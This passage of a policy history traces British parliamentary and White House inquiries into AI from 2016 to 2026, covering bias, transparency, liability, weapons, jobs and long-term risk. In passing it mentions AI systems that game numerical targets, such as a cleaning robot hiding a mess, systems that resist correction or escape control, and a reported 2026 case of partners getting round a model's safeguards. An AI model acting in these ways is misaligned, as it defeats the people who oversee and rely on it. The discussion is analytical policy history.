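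The committee used AlphaGo to illustrate the problem of transparency. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in one game with a move so strange that commentators thought the program had malfunctioned, and it could not provide an explanation for the move. The lack of an explanation hardly matters in a board game, but a patient may want to know why a program has recommended an operation. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that transparency comes in degrees. A system might be clear to its programmers but not to its users, and either group might understand it in outline but not in detail.

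The committee also expected new European data protection law, due to take effect in 2018, to create a "right to explanation" for people affected by automated decisions. Sandra Wachter and other legal scholars soon argued that the law created no such right. The committee was unsure how far the law would apply in Britain, which had voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union.

Witnesses gave the committee two accounts of how bias gets into AI. Coplin thought that programmers build their own assumptions into algorithms, and joked that British and North American programmers would write very different instructions for making tea. Two researchers from the University of Nottingham, Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada, stressed the choice of training data, which can reflect unnoticed cultural biases. The committee's main example was a Google photo app that had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas.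 The second account explains this failure better, since a system trained mostly on pictures of white people will be worse at recognising anyone else, and hiring more careful programmers would help only if they also checked the data.

One question about accountability was who should pay, or go to prison, when a machine causes harm. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, said that if Parliament left this to the courts, the law would develop only after somebody had been harmed. In July 2016 the government proposed a partial answer for driverless cars. Compulsory motor insurance would cover drivers who had handed full control to the car, and insurers could then use existing law to recover the money from a manufacturer at fault.

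Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against certain weapons, wanted a person to choose every target. He explained that "human control" could mean approving a strike on a particular vehicle, or releasing a weapon that would search a large area for anything resembling a tank. The government insisted that its weapons would always remain under human control, but saw no need for new international rules. The committee set out both positions and made no recommendation on weapons.

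### A standing commission instead of regulation

Witnesses disagreed about how soon AI would need regulation. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory argued that people trust airlines partly because aviation is highly regulated and independent experts investigate its accidents. The trade association techUK warned that too much regulation too early could stifle innovation and cause Britain to lose its lead. Jennings proposed regulating the uses of AI, since a speech-recognition program and a driverless car might use the same methods but carry very different risks.

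The committee decided it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but wanted careful scrutiny of AI to begin at once. Companies, engineers' associations and the European Parliament were all working on ethical rules, and the committee could not tell whether they were learning from one another. It quoted the head of the innovation charity Nesta, who had complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

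To fill this gap, the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI, advise the government and hold a wide public dialogue. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists and engineers, as well as people from industry, campaigning groups and the public.

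The idea came partly from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and two other groups concerned with long-term risk, which had jointly proposed a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research in the early 1980s. Her committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory, and Parliament later made this law and created a regulator to enforce it. Jennings also recommended Warnock's approach to MPs. He contrasted it with the handling of genetically modified crops, where he thought the authorities had consulted the public too late.

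The committee asked the AI commission for advice on "any regulation required on limits to [AI's] progression", but gave it no specific task on long-term risk. The White House report contained nothing comparable, since the American officials wanted faster progress. A commission with this remit could have recommended that developers stop short of some capability until they knew how to control it, much as Warnock's committee drew a line at 14 days. But the MPs did not explain the phrase, and none of the evidence they quoted called for a limit on general AI.

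The commission would probably have started with bias, transparency and the other immediate issues that filled the report. It could have taken up general AI later, because it would have been permanent and its remit covered "potential developments" as well as recent ones. That would have depended on its members, and the committee did not reserve a place for anyone who studied long-term risk. The commission could only have advised, and the committee did not propose a budget for it.

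### Skills and robots

Half of the committee's eight formal conclusions and recommendations concerned skills and the robotics industry, and these were its sharpest criticisms of the government.

Osborne and Frey had estimated that 35 percent of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. They had worked with the consultancy Deloitte. Its vice-chairman, Angus Knowles-Cutler, told MPs that Deloitte had calculated that technology eliminated about 800,000 British jobs in 15 years and helped create 3.5 million others, which paid £10,000 a year more on average. Deloitte also found that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable to future automation as those paying £100,000 or more. Osborne expected new occupations to appear, but worried that a lorry driver who lost work to a driverless vehicle might find only a service job at much lower pay.

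Most witnesses agreed that people would need new skills. Rose Luckin, who researched educational technology at University College London, told MPs that schools concentrated on routine mental skills, the ones easiest to automate. The committee found the government's preparations poor. A Digital Strategy due in January 2016 had not appeared. In July, ministers had announced the closure of the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, an official body that had studied how automation might change work by 2030. The committee called for the strategy "without delay", and for education and training that would let people learn new skills throughout their lives.

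Britain was also slow to adopt robots. It installed about 2,400 in 2015, compared with 75,000 in China, according to Paul Mason of Innovate UK. The manufacturer ABB Robotics said Britain had 31 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, while Germany had about 160. Research was stronger, but the prime minister's science advisers had calculated in 2015 that 80 percent of its funding came from the European Union.

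In March 2015 Greg Clark, then the science minister, promised a leadership council to bring together the robotics industry, researchers and government, but it never met. When the committee asked why, the business department, which Clark had headed since July 2016, replied that "things have moved on" and pointed to meetings of senior officials and a forthcoming industrial strategy. The committee asked again for the council, and for a national robotics strategy that would include a new institute. Nelson had guessed that such an institute would cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

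### Comparison with the White House report

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the White House and Commons reports with one from the European Parliament. They judged that all three dealt adequately with various ethical, social and economic topics, but lacked an overarching political vision and a long-term strategy for a "good AI society". They dated their first version 23 December 2016, three days after the White House published its study of jobs, which they treated as part of the American report.

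| Subject | White House report | Commons report |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | About a page, with a forecast that it was at least decades away | One paragraph and no forecast |
| Monitoring | A subcommittee of officials would watch for milestones | A commission of outside members would examine developments |
| Regulation | Adapt existing rules where necessary | Too soon for rules covering the whole field |
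| Fairness | Agencies should test systems used in decisions about individuals | Bias needed continuing attention |
| Autonomous weapons | Finish a government-wide policy | No recommendation |
| Jobs | A separate report by the end of 2016 | A Digital Strategy and lifelong training |

The praise in this verdict is generous to the Commons committee. The committee identified the main ethical problems and explained them clearly, but the only remedy it proposed was the commission. The American officials at least recommended that agencies test their own systems for fairness.

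The criticism about vision is mostly right. Both reports favoured AI that was safe, fair and good for the economy, but didn't consider what to do when those aims conflicted. For instance, neither settled how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a system that can explain its diagnoses. The White House economists came closer to a political vision with their proposals on unions and taxes. The MPs left the choice of principles to the commission they proposed.

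The criticism about strategy applies better to the White House than to the committee. The American officials belonged to the government and could have set priorities and deadlines, but they committed no money and set almost no dates. A select committee cannot write a national strategy, but it can tell ministers that they lack one, as the Commons committee did for both robotics and digital skills.

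Cath and colleagues were asking for a plan for society as a whole, which is different from preparing for long-term risk. The reports were weak on both, though the Americans did more about the risk. They gave reasons for their view of it and proposed monitoring and research, while the MPs only quoted a warning.

### The government's reply

The Alan Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission on 21 October 2016, nine days after the report came out. The government replied to the report on 16 January 2017, about five weeks past the customary two months.

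By then ministers had another source of advice, a review of the governance of data and machine learning by the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences. The Royal Society (2016) had pointed out on the day of the committee's report that this review was already under way. The day after the government replied to the committee, the review's two leaders welcomed the reply in a statement from the Royal Society (2017). They were pleased by the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation for AI.

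That was much vaguer than the committee's request, since a government can consult experts without giving them a permanent institution. Ministers never set up the commission at the Turing Institute, and they chose a different model for the advisory bodies they created later. The committee had little time to press them because its inquiry ended on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election.

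## The House of Lords inquiry into artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2018

Eight weeks after the Commons inquiry ended, the House of Lords created a temporary committee devoted to AI. On 29 June 2017 it appointed 13 members to consider "the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". They had until 31 March 2018 to report, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence appointed by House of Lords* (2017). The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, was a Liberal Democrat and a partner in the law firm DLA Piper who already co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI. Other members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford.

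Because the Lords committee had only one subject, it could hear from far more people than the MPs had. Its final report, *AI in the UK* (2018), records 223 pieces of written evidence and 57 witnesses, who appeared at 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited DeepMind and several groups in Cambridge, took a lesson in programming a neural network, and had a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre.

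### The call for evidence and the submissions

The House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017), dated 19 July, contained 11 questions for the public. They covered the pace of progress, jobs, public understanding, large companies' control of data, opaque systems and regulation. The committee asked how AI might develop over 5, 10 and 20 years, and whether the excitement about it was justified. It also requested "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples, which are easier to give for existing systems, such as hiring programs, than for hypothetical ones. No question mentioned general AI or loss of control. The word "safety" appeared once, in a note suggesting topics for the question on ethics.

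The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk discussed catastrophe under ethics in its submission, which its researcher Simon Beard wrote with help from colleagues. The centre's *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises the submission in three parts. In the first, Beard asked the committee to consider who would receive the benefits of AI as well as how large they would be. In the second, he discussed the possibility that future advances would pose a catastrophic risk. In the third, he considered what governments could do and warned that their intervention might make the problem worse as well as better.

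Its sister organisation in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, sent a separate submission, written mainly by its director, Stephen Cave. The centre studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades, and committee members met its academics that November. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute also submitted evidence. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on the finished report, describes this evidence as explicit about long-term safety and mentions that the institute offered to support policy work on the subject. The commentator urged the Lords to accept the offer.

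Sceptics also responded to the call for evidence. Wallace (2017) wrote *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* for the Center for Data Innovation, which had asked OSTP the year before to dispel fears of superintelligence. He saw little or no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, in which he included mass unemployment, loss of privacy, bias and human extinction. He was more concerned that AI developers should have enough data. His list grouped bias, which researchers had documented in systems already in use by 2017, with extinction, the case for which still depended on reasoning about future systems. The committee went on to take bias seriously and leave extinction aside.

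Two other witnesses, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and the technology writer John Naughton, argued that talk of superintelligent machines, which they considered a remote threat, was distracting people from more immediate problems. This might be true of newspaper coverage, where space is limited, but a committee with nine months and 22 hearings could have devoted one hearing to general AI without neglecting anything else.

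### Bostrom and Wooldridge before the committee

Bostrom was one of three witnesses at the first hearing, on 10 October 2017. The others were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who was finishing a review of the AI industry for the government, and Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford. The House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows that Clement-Jones opened by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". Bostrom kept to that period in his answer, talking about basic research, self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than explaining the argument of *Superintelligence*. Hall remarked that most of his examples were negative.

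Hall expected automation to create more jobs than it destroyed but thought this would be no comfort to truck drivers, and she suggested that society should place more value on work such as caring for the elderly. Bostrom doubted that AI would be the main cause of job losses within ten years. He thought other changes, such as online shopping, might matter more, so he preferred a general labour market policy to one aimed at AI.

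Wooldridge had told the committee in writing that there had been essentially no progress towards general AI. When Ridley asked him to explain, he described general AI as the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one they were having. He said it was "not in sight at the moment", though it might still be possible. He thought all the real progress of the past decade had been in narrow AI, where a program can repeat a task many times and learn from its mistakes.

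Giddens wondered whether the obstacle was logical and cited the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The replies make sense to readers outside, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Giddens added that a machine would have to act in the world and know human society thoroughly to master meaning, and he could not see how AI would do this.

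Bostrom replied that modern systems differed from those Searle had in mind. In an old program the letter A might stand for "apple", but nothing connected it to any fruit. A neural network can learn what apples look like from many pictures, and a robot could connect that knowledge to the movements needed to pick one up. This weakens Searle's objection but doesn't fully answer it, since he could say that a robot also only follows rules. The dispute matters less for long-term risk than it seems, because a system that runs a power grid badly and resists correction is dangerous whether or not it understands anything.

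The same applies to Wooldridge's definition, because the case that Bostrom and MIRI had made did not depend on consciousness. Even if Wooldridge was right that nobody was close to building a conscious machine, this told the committee little about when machines might match people at most kinds of work.

### General AI in the report

The committee published its report on 16 April 2018. It defined general AI more broadly than Wooldridge had, as a machine that could think with, or convincingly simulate, the full range of human intellectual capacities and perhaps surpass them. Unless otherwise specified, the report used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI, because the committee thought narrow systems had made great progress and would probably affect people's lives most, while there had been "little to no progress" on general AI.

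The only footnote for the second reason cited Wooldridge's written evidence. He was well qualified, but his statement to the committee was about conscious machines, and other specialists were less sure that general AI was remote. In May 2017 a team led by Katja Grace had published a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years, and a 50 percent chance within 45. The median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Such surveys are poor forecasts, but they show that many people in the field did not rule the danger out.

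Progress was also hard to recognise at the time. In June 2017, the month the Lords appointed the committee, Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translation. It later became the basis of language models that could handle a wide range of tasks.

The committee returned to superintelligence in a chapter on public attitudes, where it reported Walsh and Naughton's view that the subject was a distraction. In the summary, the committee itself judged the real opportunities and risks of AI to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It made no recommendation on general AI. The three chapters on data, the AI industry and work take up 49 of the main text's 115 pages.

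The committee struck this balance partly because of the history of British AI policy. It had commissioned a doctoral student, Angélica Agredo Montealegre, to research that history, which was mostly disappointing. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical official report on the field and doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century. The Alvey Programme of the 1980s spent £350 million on computing research, including AI, and failed in its main aim of making British technology companies more competitive. The committee expected commercial interest to last longer this time because companies were already selling AI products, but it advised caution about the excitement.

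Past disappointments are a good reason to discount confident promises, but they are weaker evidence that a technology will stay limited, since each failure came from methods that researchers have since replaced. The committee cited Luke Muehlhauser's finding that many early AI researchers made more moderate forecasts than popular accounts suggest. Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, did this research for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on long-term risk. The committee used his history of forecasting but did not take up the concern that had led him to study it.

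Another reason was fear of a public backlash. Researchers told the committee that films and sensational journalism had given people too negative a view of AI, and that the public might reject it as they had genetically modified crops. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline doubled an article's readership. But David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, thought researchers were responsible for getting better stories into the press, and other witnesses accused scientists of exaggerating what AI could do in order to win grants. The committee concluded that the government should build public confidence in the use of AI and also explain the risks, rather than try to promote a wholly positive view.

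### Data, explanations and work

The committee was most worried about the power of a few large companies. Machine learning gives them an advantage that tends to grow, because a product with more users collects more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. A new competitor may have an equally good method but no data to train it on. The committee asked the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review how the big technology companies used data and whether they were monopolising it.

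Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute explained why "ownership" was the wrong idea to apply to data. The record of a phone call, for example, concerns both callers and the companies that carried the call, and any of them can hold a copy without depriving the rest. The committee therefore wrote about control of data rather than ownership. It supported "data trusts", under which organisations share data on agreed terms, and a right for people to move their data from one company to another.

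The committee treated the health service as a case study for the whole report and wanted it to use AI for the public good. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patients' records, and in July 2017 the data protection regulator found that the hospitals had broken the law. Lord Hollick asked the first witnesses how Britain could protect patients' privacy while keeping some of the economic value from going straight to Silicon Valley.

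The Lords went further on opaque systems than either the White House or the MPs. They thought nobody should deploy AI that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. If a neural network could not do so, its developers might have to delay its use. For serious decisions, a hospital choosing between a more accurate diagnosis and one that a doctor can explain would therefore have to choose the one the doctor can explain, even if the opaque program would save more patients. The rule is one of the few in the report that would also restrain a very powerful system, because the harder such a system was to understand, the longer its makers would have to keep it out of use.

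The committee was less strict about telling people when AI was making decisions about them, proposing a voluntary scheme designed by the industry. It cited as a precedent AdChoices, a logo that marks advertisements aimed at particular internet users, but called it "largely ineffective". The committee hoped companies would learn from that failure but did not say what should be done if they repeated it.

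The committee expected AI to improve many jobs, eliminate many others and create new ones, but it did not estimate the numbers. It wanted substantial public investment in training, possibly starting with the new National Retraining Scheme, and wanted schools to teach the ethics of technology along with computing. Miles Berry, who had helped draft the computing curriculum, told the committee that ministers had removed much of the material on social effects to make room for subjects such as binary arithmetic.

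### Liability and criminal misuse

The chapter on risks covers legal liability, crime and weapons. Liability is difficult because negligence ordinarily depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen. Suppose a program that sets drug doses keeps learning after a hospital installs it, and a year later begins to set doses too high for patients with a rare condition. The developer may have tested it properly, and the hospital may have followed the instructions. A court could find that nobody was negligent, leaving the patients without compensation, or stretch the law to make somebody pay.

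Witnesses disagreed about whether existing law could deal with such cases, and the committee did not take a side. It asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine the question and recommend changes if necessary. That was sensible for ordinary accidents, but liability works partly by making developers more careful, and it does this less well when the possible damage far exceeds what any company could pay.

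On crime, the committee heard from Chris Hankin of Imperial College London and Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute. Both said that defenders were already using machine learning to spot unusual traffic on computer networks. Briers had seen no evidence of malicious software that used AI, but expected it to appear within five to ten years. He thought states would develop it first and other attackers would have it about a decade later.

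Ridley was doubtful. He recalled "blood-curdling" presentations from 10 or 15 years earlier, which had predicted that viruses would soon make computing impossible, and asked whether there was a lesson in the failure of those predictions. Briers thought there was, but he partly credited government agencies and companies that had improved their security. Ridley's example doesn't show whether the warnings were wrong or people prevented the disaster by acting on them. The same problem arises when judging warnings about AI by whether the disaster happens.

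Groups concerned with long-term risk influenced the committee more on the misuse of AI than on general AI. In February 2018, 26 experts published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from organisations including the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and OpenAI. The committee cited it when discussing fraudulent emails tailored to their victims. These emails took criminals a lot of work at the time, but AI could produce them in bulk. The committee asked funders of AI research to require applicants to show that they understood how others might misuse their results. Funders could also apply this rule to research on more general systems, although the committee did not discuss this.

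### Autonomous weapons

The committee was bluntest about the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system, which required a machine to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". According to Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who gave evidence and campaigned against autonomous weapons, most states at the United Nations used a much lower threshold. Army Technology quotes his summary of that threshold, under which a weapon is autonomous if it operates without human intervention after launch or selects and attacks targets by itself.

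The difference matters in practice for weapons like the one Richard Moyes had described to MPs, which searches a large area for anything resembling a tank. Most governments would call it autonomous because it picks its own targets, but the British definition would exclude it because it does not understand anyone's intentions. Britain could therefore buy this weapon even after promising never to build autonomous ones.

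The committee called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments. It thought the difference limited Britain's part in international talks and made a common definition harder to reach. It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree new wording within eight months. In *Lords AI committee*, Moyes's group, Article 36, welcomed the criticism and placed the official definition in "the realm of science fiction".

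A machine that understands what its commanders want and works out how to achieve it would need something close to general AI, so the ministry had defined a current problem as a distant one. The Lords objected because they wanted policy to deal with machines that existed or soon would. They gave superintelligence little space for much the same reason.

### Five principles for an AI code

The committee agreed with the MPs and the White House that a general law on AI would be premature, and thought that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. It proposed an ethical code to give companies and public bodies some common rules in the meantime. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the government was setting up, would write the code with help from the Alan Turing Institute and others. It would be voluntary, but Parliament could later use it as the basis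 for regulation. The committee suggested five principles:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

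The committee's interest in ethics was partly commercial. In UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), the committee presented ethics as the best way for Britain to gain from AI. Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018) described ethics as the niche the Lords thought realistic for Britain. The committee also wanted the government to convene a global summit on international norms for AI.

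Most of the principles are too general to settle a hard case. The fifth is more definite. Taken literally, it would rule out autonomous weapons, which the committee did not ask the government to ban. It might also rule out an example from the report's opening description of an ordinary day, in which a bank customer talks to "Sarah" on the telephone, realises that she is software, and doesn't particularly mind. The committee presented this as AI that was in use or nearly so, and did not say whether it counted as deception.

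The fifth principle is also the closest thing in the report to a rule about long-term risk, since an AI system without the power to hurt or deceive people could hardly escape their control. But it addresses the people who decide what powers to give a machine, whereas Bostrom was concerned about powers that a system might acquire for itself. Preventing that would require technical research of the kind the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed to OSTP, and the Lords did not recommend any such research.

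### The government's response

The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) came out on 28 June, 12 days later than the customary two months. A minister later told the Lords that it had arrived "within the appropriate number of weeks", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital industries, called the committee's report timely and well informed in their covering letter.

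Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) called the government's reply broadly supportive and noted its heavy reliance on three new bodies: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; the Office for AI, a unit of civil servants; and the AI Council, which was to represent the industry. The government had announced its plans for new AI institutions in an industrial strategy in November 2017, while the committee was still hearing witnesses. Much of its agreement with the Lords therefore committed it to little beyond its existing plans.

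Ministers left the proposed code mainly to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They were still consulting the public on the centre's role, so a code was unlikely to come as quickly as the committee had wanted.

They promised no new law on liability either. The Law Commission had started a three-year review of the law on driverless vehicles in March 2018, and an Act passed that July made insurers pay the victims of accidents caused by cars driving themselves. These measures dealt with the most pressing example, but they did not change the position of a patient harmed by a program that sets drug doses.

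The government refused to change its definition of autonomous weapons. On 1 May, 15 days after the committee's report, the Ministry of Defence told a member of Parliament that it had "no plans to change the definition". In the answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the ministry said that a United Nations group of experts was still considering the subject. The ministry was therefore defending the definition by citing the lack of international agreement, which the committee had argued the definition was hindering.

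The report made no recommendation on long-term risk for the government to accept or reject. When the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, Clement-Jones praised his committee's "high degree of unanimity", according to Hansard (2018). The committee had allowed eight months for a new definition of autonomous weapons, and with four weeks left at the time of the debate, the ministry was still using the old one.

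## What became of the recommendations, 2017 to 2026

The American officials had 100 days to act on their October 2016 reports before Donald Trump became president. OSTP then had no confirmed director until January 2019, and many of its staff left. Obama's economists had published a report on AI and American jobs in December 2016, but in March 2017 the new treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said he was not worried about AI taking those jobs because that was 50 to 100 years away.

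Several later policies resemble the advice of 2016 to 2018, but that does not show that the advice influenced them. Governments can reach similar ideas independently, especially after a shock such as OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A later document that reprints the earlier one, or a body that keeps its original remit, is better evidence of influence. The American research plan is the clearest case.

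### The research plan

In 2018 the Trump administration created a Select Committee on AI, made up of the heads of the main research agencies, and told it to update the 2016 plan. Nearly 50 people and organisations sent comments, and none wanted to drop any of its seven strategies. The National Science and Technology Council therefore reprinted the old text in June 2019 with minor edits, put new material in shaded boxes above it, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with companies and universities. Congress then required a plan, with an update at least every three years, in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

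The Biden administration rewrote much more of the text. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept the eight strategies and added a ninth on international cooperation. Its passage on long-term safety differs sharply from the earlier one.

| Version | Long-term danger | Research proposed |
|---|---|---|
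| 2016 | Software might eventually rewrite itself without human programmers | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning and values that resist modification |
| 2019 | Same text | The same four, plus safety and containment methods that keep pace with AI's capability |
| 2023 | "Existential risk" from general AI, through self-modification "or other means" | More research, with no methods named |
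| 2025 consultation | None mentioned | Security and reliability, among many other examples |

Reprinting the 2016 passage in 2019 kept it in force, but there is little sign that it influenced any funding. The council listed safety and security programmes that agencies had started since 2016. Three, run by the research arms of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, dealt with attacks on AI, such as feeding a system misleading data. Others covered driverless vehicles and military ethics. None of the examples concerned self-modifying systems or value alignment.

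The 2023 version of the federal research plan is more alarming and less useful. Officials added existential risk but dropped the four proposals that a researcher could have turned into a grant application. They also listed "specification gaming", in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the job, as a long-term risk. In 2016, officials had treated the same fault, illustrated by a cleaning robot that hides a mess, as a problem for existing research.

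Before that revision, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, had advised care in its *Recommendations to OSTP* with long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. The 2019 plan had a section on each. The 2023 plan has no section on human-like AI, but it still supports work towards general-purpose systems and adds that they will need appropriate safeguards. CSET may have contributed to the change, though by then anyone revising the plan would have had to deal with large language models.

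Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that April his officials asked the public how to rewrite the plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) aimed to make the United States "the unrivaled world leader" in AI. It kept the 2016 argument that government should pay for research that companies neglect, but applied it to subjects such as new hardware, scientific discovery and national security. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, published the replies on 11 June as *Comments Received in Response to Request for Information* (2025). In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for the publication of a new research plan.

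That plan does not seem to have appeared. On 4 December 2026, it was not among the ten most recent items on the White House's page of OSTP news, which went back to May. This is weak evidence because officials could have released the plan elsewhere, but they would normally announce a new national plan.

Research on controlling AI kept a place in policy through a different document, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which a 2022 law required OSTP's director to produce. The strategy came out in August. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), it lists "interpretability and control" among 12 parts of AI in which the United States intends to lead, where interpretability means working out how a system reaches its results. The 2016 plan had called for similar research, but the new strategy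 treats it as part of a technological contest and takes its aims from Trump's own security strategy.

### The subcommittee and its milestones

Obama administration officials who thought general AI was decades away had wanted the AI subcommittee to watch for milestones that might show it was coming sooner. The subcommittee survived the change of president, but by 2019 the National Science and Technology Council's description of its job no longer mentioned milestones. The council described it as the working arm of the new Select Committee, responsible for the research plan and for policy issues such as standards and education.

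The 2023 description of the remit used almost the same words as the 2016 one. Officials often copy such descriptions from one document to the next, so the repetition shows only that the remit existed on paper. No public series of reports appeared, but private reports may exist, because the original recommendation asked for regular reports to senior officials and left publication optional. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* records what federal agencies were doing in AI research, not how close AI had come to human ability.

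*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also asked companies to keep the government informed voluntarily. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that made some reporting compulsory. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of safety tests. The order did not cite the 2016 report, and its immediate cause was the rapid progress of language models. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

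The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, is now responsible for part of the monitoring. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the AI center had published evaluations of several models, including a preliminary assessment, made with its British counterpart, of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cybersecurity capabilities. But there was no public record of how agencies used the findings, and the 2016 officials had not planned what to do with their findings either.

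The Wilson Center also describes a less formal warning in March 2026, when leaders of the AI company Anthropic told the White House that its new system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions. In June, the government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The company had told officials about a large advance, as the 2016 report recommended, but the government acted in response to a specific security failure and had no threshold agreed beforehand.

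### Cars, fairness and weapons

Some of the more ordinary advice fared better. In September 2016 the transportation department had asked makers of driverless cars to complete a 15-point safety assessment. Trump's officials continued Obama's policy, shortening the list and keeping it voluntary. The National Science and Technology Council reported that 14 companies had published assessments by May 2019. In June 2021 the road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. These reports supplied some of the data the White House had wanted companies to share in 2016, but left out near misses.

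The 2016 report recommended that agencies test systems used in decisions about individuals. Biden's budget office issued a similar instruction in March 2024, telling agencies to assess AI that affected people's rights or safety. Trump's budget office replaced the instructions in April 2025 but kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. Neither president needed the 2016 report to reach this position, and its survival under both suggests the idea had become fairly uncontroversial. On weapons, the report recommended a single policy across the government, whereas the Pentagon revised its own directive in January 2023.

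### British advisers and the ethical code

Instead of the standing commission MPs had wanted, the British government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was less independent and less permanent than the commission would have been. The centre began work in November 2018 and studied subjects including biased algorithms and the targeting of people online. Ministers had promised to establish it in law, which might have protected its independence, but never did. They let its advisory board lapse in September 2023 and renamed the remaining staff the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024.

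The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did not produce the ethical code that the Lords had proposed in 2018. In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up the work of temporary committees, published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. The committee thought it was time to move from deciding what the ethics were to building them into AI systems. It asked the Centre to set national standards, and called for a committee of Cabinet ministers whose first task would be a five-year strategy.

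The government published a ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021. The Lords deserve some of the credit, as does the industry's AI Council, which had also called for a strategy that January. In March 2023 ministers gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. Two or three of these overlap with the five the Lords had proposed. Ministers left out the Lords' principle closest to long-term risk, the rule against giving AI the power to hurt or deceive people.

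Progress on the committee's other requests was slow. The Law Commission's work on driverless vehicles led to an Act of Parliament in 2024. The commission published a discussion paper on liability for AI in general in July 2025, seven years after the Lords had asked for a review, but proposed no reforms. In December 2023 another Lords committee was still asking the government to adopt a workable definition of autonomous weapons.

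The Lords had also wanted a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a common ethical framework. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it was not the one the Lords had proposed. It came nearly four years after their deadline and was about the dangers of the most advanced AI.

### Long-term risk enters British policy

In its 2021 strategy, the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously and promised to assess it. Neither parliamentary inquiry had sought such a statement, and three years earlier the Lords had called the real dangers of AI far more mundane. The strategy set up no body to study the risk, and the promise had little visible effect for the next 18 months.

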